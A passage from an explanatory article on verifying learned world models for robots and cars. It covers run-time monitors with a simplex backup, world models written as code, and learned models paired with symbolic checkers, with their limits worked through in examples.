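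Starting with software makes sense because the verifier has full access to a program's state. For scientific models, such as those of weather and climate, the thesis suggests that verifiers may have to check for consistency instead of correctness, which would not rule out wrong predictions.

### Checking the model while it runs

*Run-time monitoring* compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a safer mode when they disagree. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulator that represents the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. Nobody has proved how accurate the springs are. A monitor could compare real bounces with predicted ones and hand over to a backup controller if they diverge.

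The design she describes in most detail, the *black-box simplex architecture*, needs only very short predictions. An advanced controller drives as long as a simple backup could still take over safely. For a car, the backup might be full braking at 7.9 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the monitor must keep it at least that far from any obstacle. If the monitor predicts two steps ahead at 20 steps per second, its prediction has to be right for only a tenth of a second, in which the car moves two metres.

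Fresh measurements keep errors from compounding, but a model with an error in one step out of 1,000 is still wrong about once every 50 seconds. Most of these errors do no harm, because the car is usually far from the limit.

The guarantee holds only if the world behaves as the model allows, and the monitor checks that condition. This answers the same commenter's objection that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. A more serious difficulty is that the backup also relies on assumptions. On ice, where the car might brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 20 metres per second takes 200 metres, so an alarm at 25 metres is far too late. False alarms also add up, since a monitor that wrongly intervenes in one step out of 10,000 would brake the car about every eight minutes. The monitor can react only to what its sensors measure, so it can't detect that a box is heavier than the model assumes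 until the robot pushes it.

### World models written as code

A readable program, like the DEVS simulators, is one alternative to a learned simulator. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the rules of a small world, such as a hospital queue, as code. They accept the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test states without breaking declared conditions, for example that no queue has a negative length. A second language model can also review the program.

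The accepted programs matched hand-written reference worlds in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. A language model that predicted each next state directly completed none of the 24 correctly and made its first mistake after 2.3 steps on average. This difference follows from $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A program with the correct rules has $\epsilon = 0$, so the expression equals 1 for a rollout of any length.

"Verified" here means only that a program passed checks on sample states. These checks are tests rather than proofs, and they cover only the declared conditions. When a weak language model wrote the code, every program passed the checks, but none had all the rules right. Schwoebel and colleagues acknowledge that a world with subtly wrong rules will produce wrong results with no sign of uncertainty.

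A solver can prove properties of such a program. For a program that computes how far a pushed box slides, it could show that the box never speeds up after the push, for every mass and coefficient of friction, but not that the coefficient for a particular table is 0.25. Code world models also can't represent anything that people can't write down as rules over named variables. They don't work with pixels, so a separate network must turn the camera image into those variables, and any errors it makes end up in the program's input.

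### Learned models with a symbolic layer

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) proposes keeping the learned model and attaching a simpler symbolic one that a model checker can analyse. The agent would estimate how much the two models and the real environment disagree, and update this estimate as it collects data. When the agent meets a new situation, a language model would write a small program describing it, a checker such as STORM would look for violations, and the language model would revise the program. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments, but it builds on earlier work that measured such errors in learned models.

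In one of his examples, a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a shortcut. The world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data contain none of the forklifts that use it. The verifier should mark the route as uncertified. To do that, it needs an error estimate for the shortcut itself, not an average over the places the robot has already been.

Delgrange writes that current estimates of this error are conservative and mostly static. They assume that the data keep coming from the same distribution, or that the agent has already explored everywhere. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness when a controller tries something new. A related method, *safe policy improvement*, keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a new policy only if it does at least as well as the old one under every one of those models. The method needs a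 lot of data and so far works mainly in small settings.

With this approach, the guarantee covers only the places where the robot has enough data. Before the robot can use the shortcut, someone has to find out about the forklifts, and the guarantee doesn't cover driving the robot in to look.
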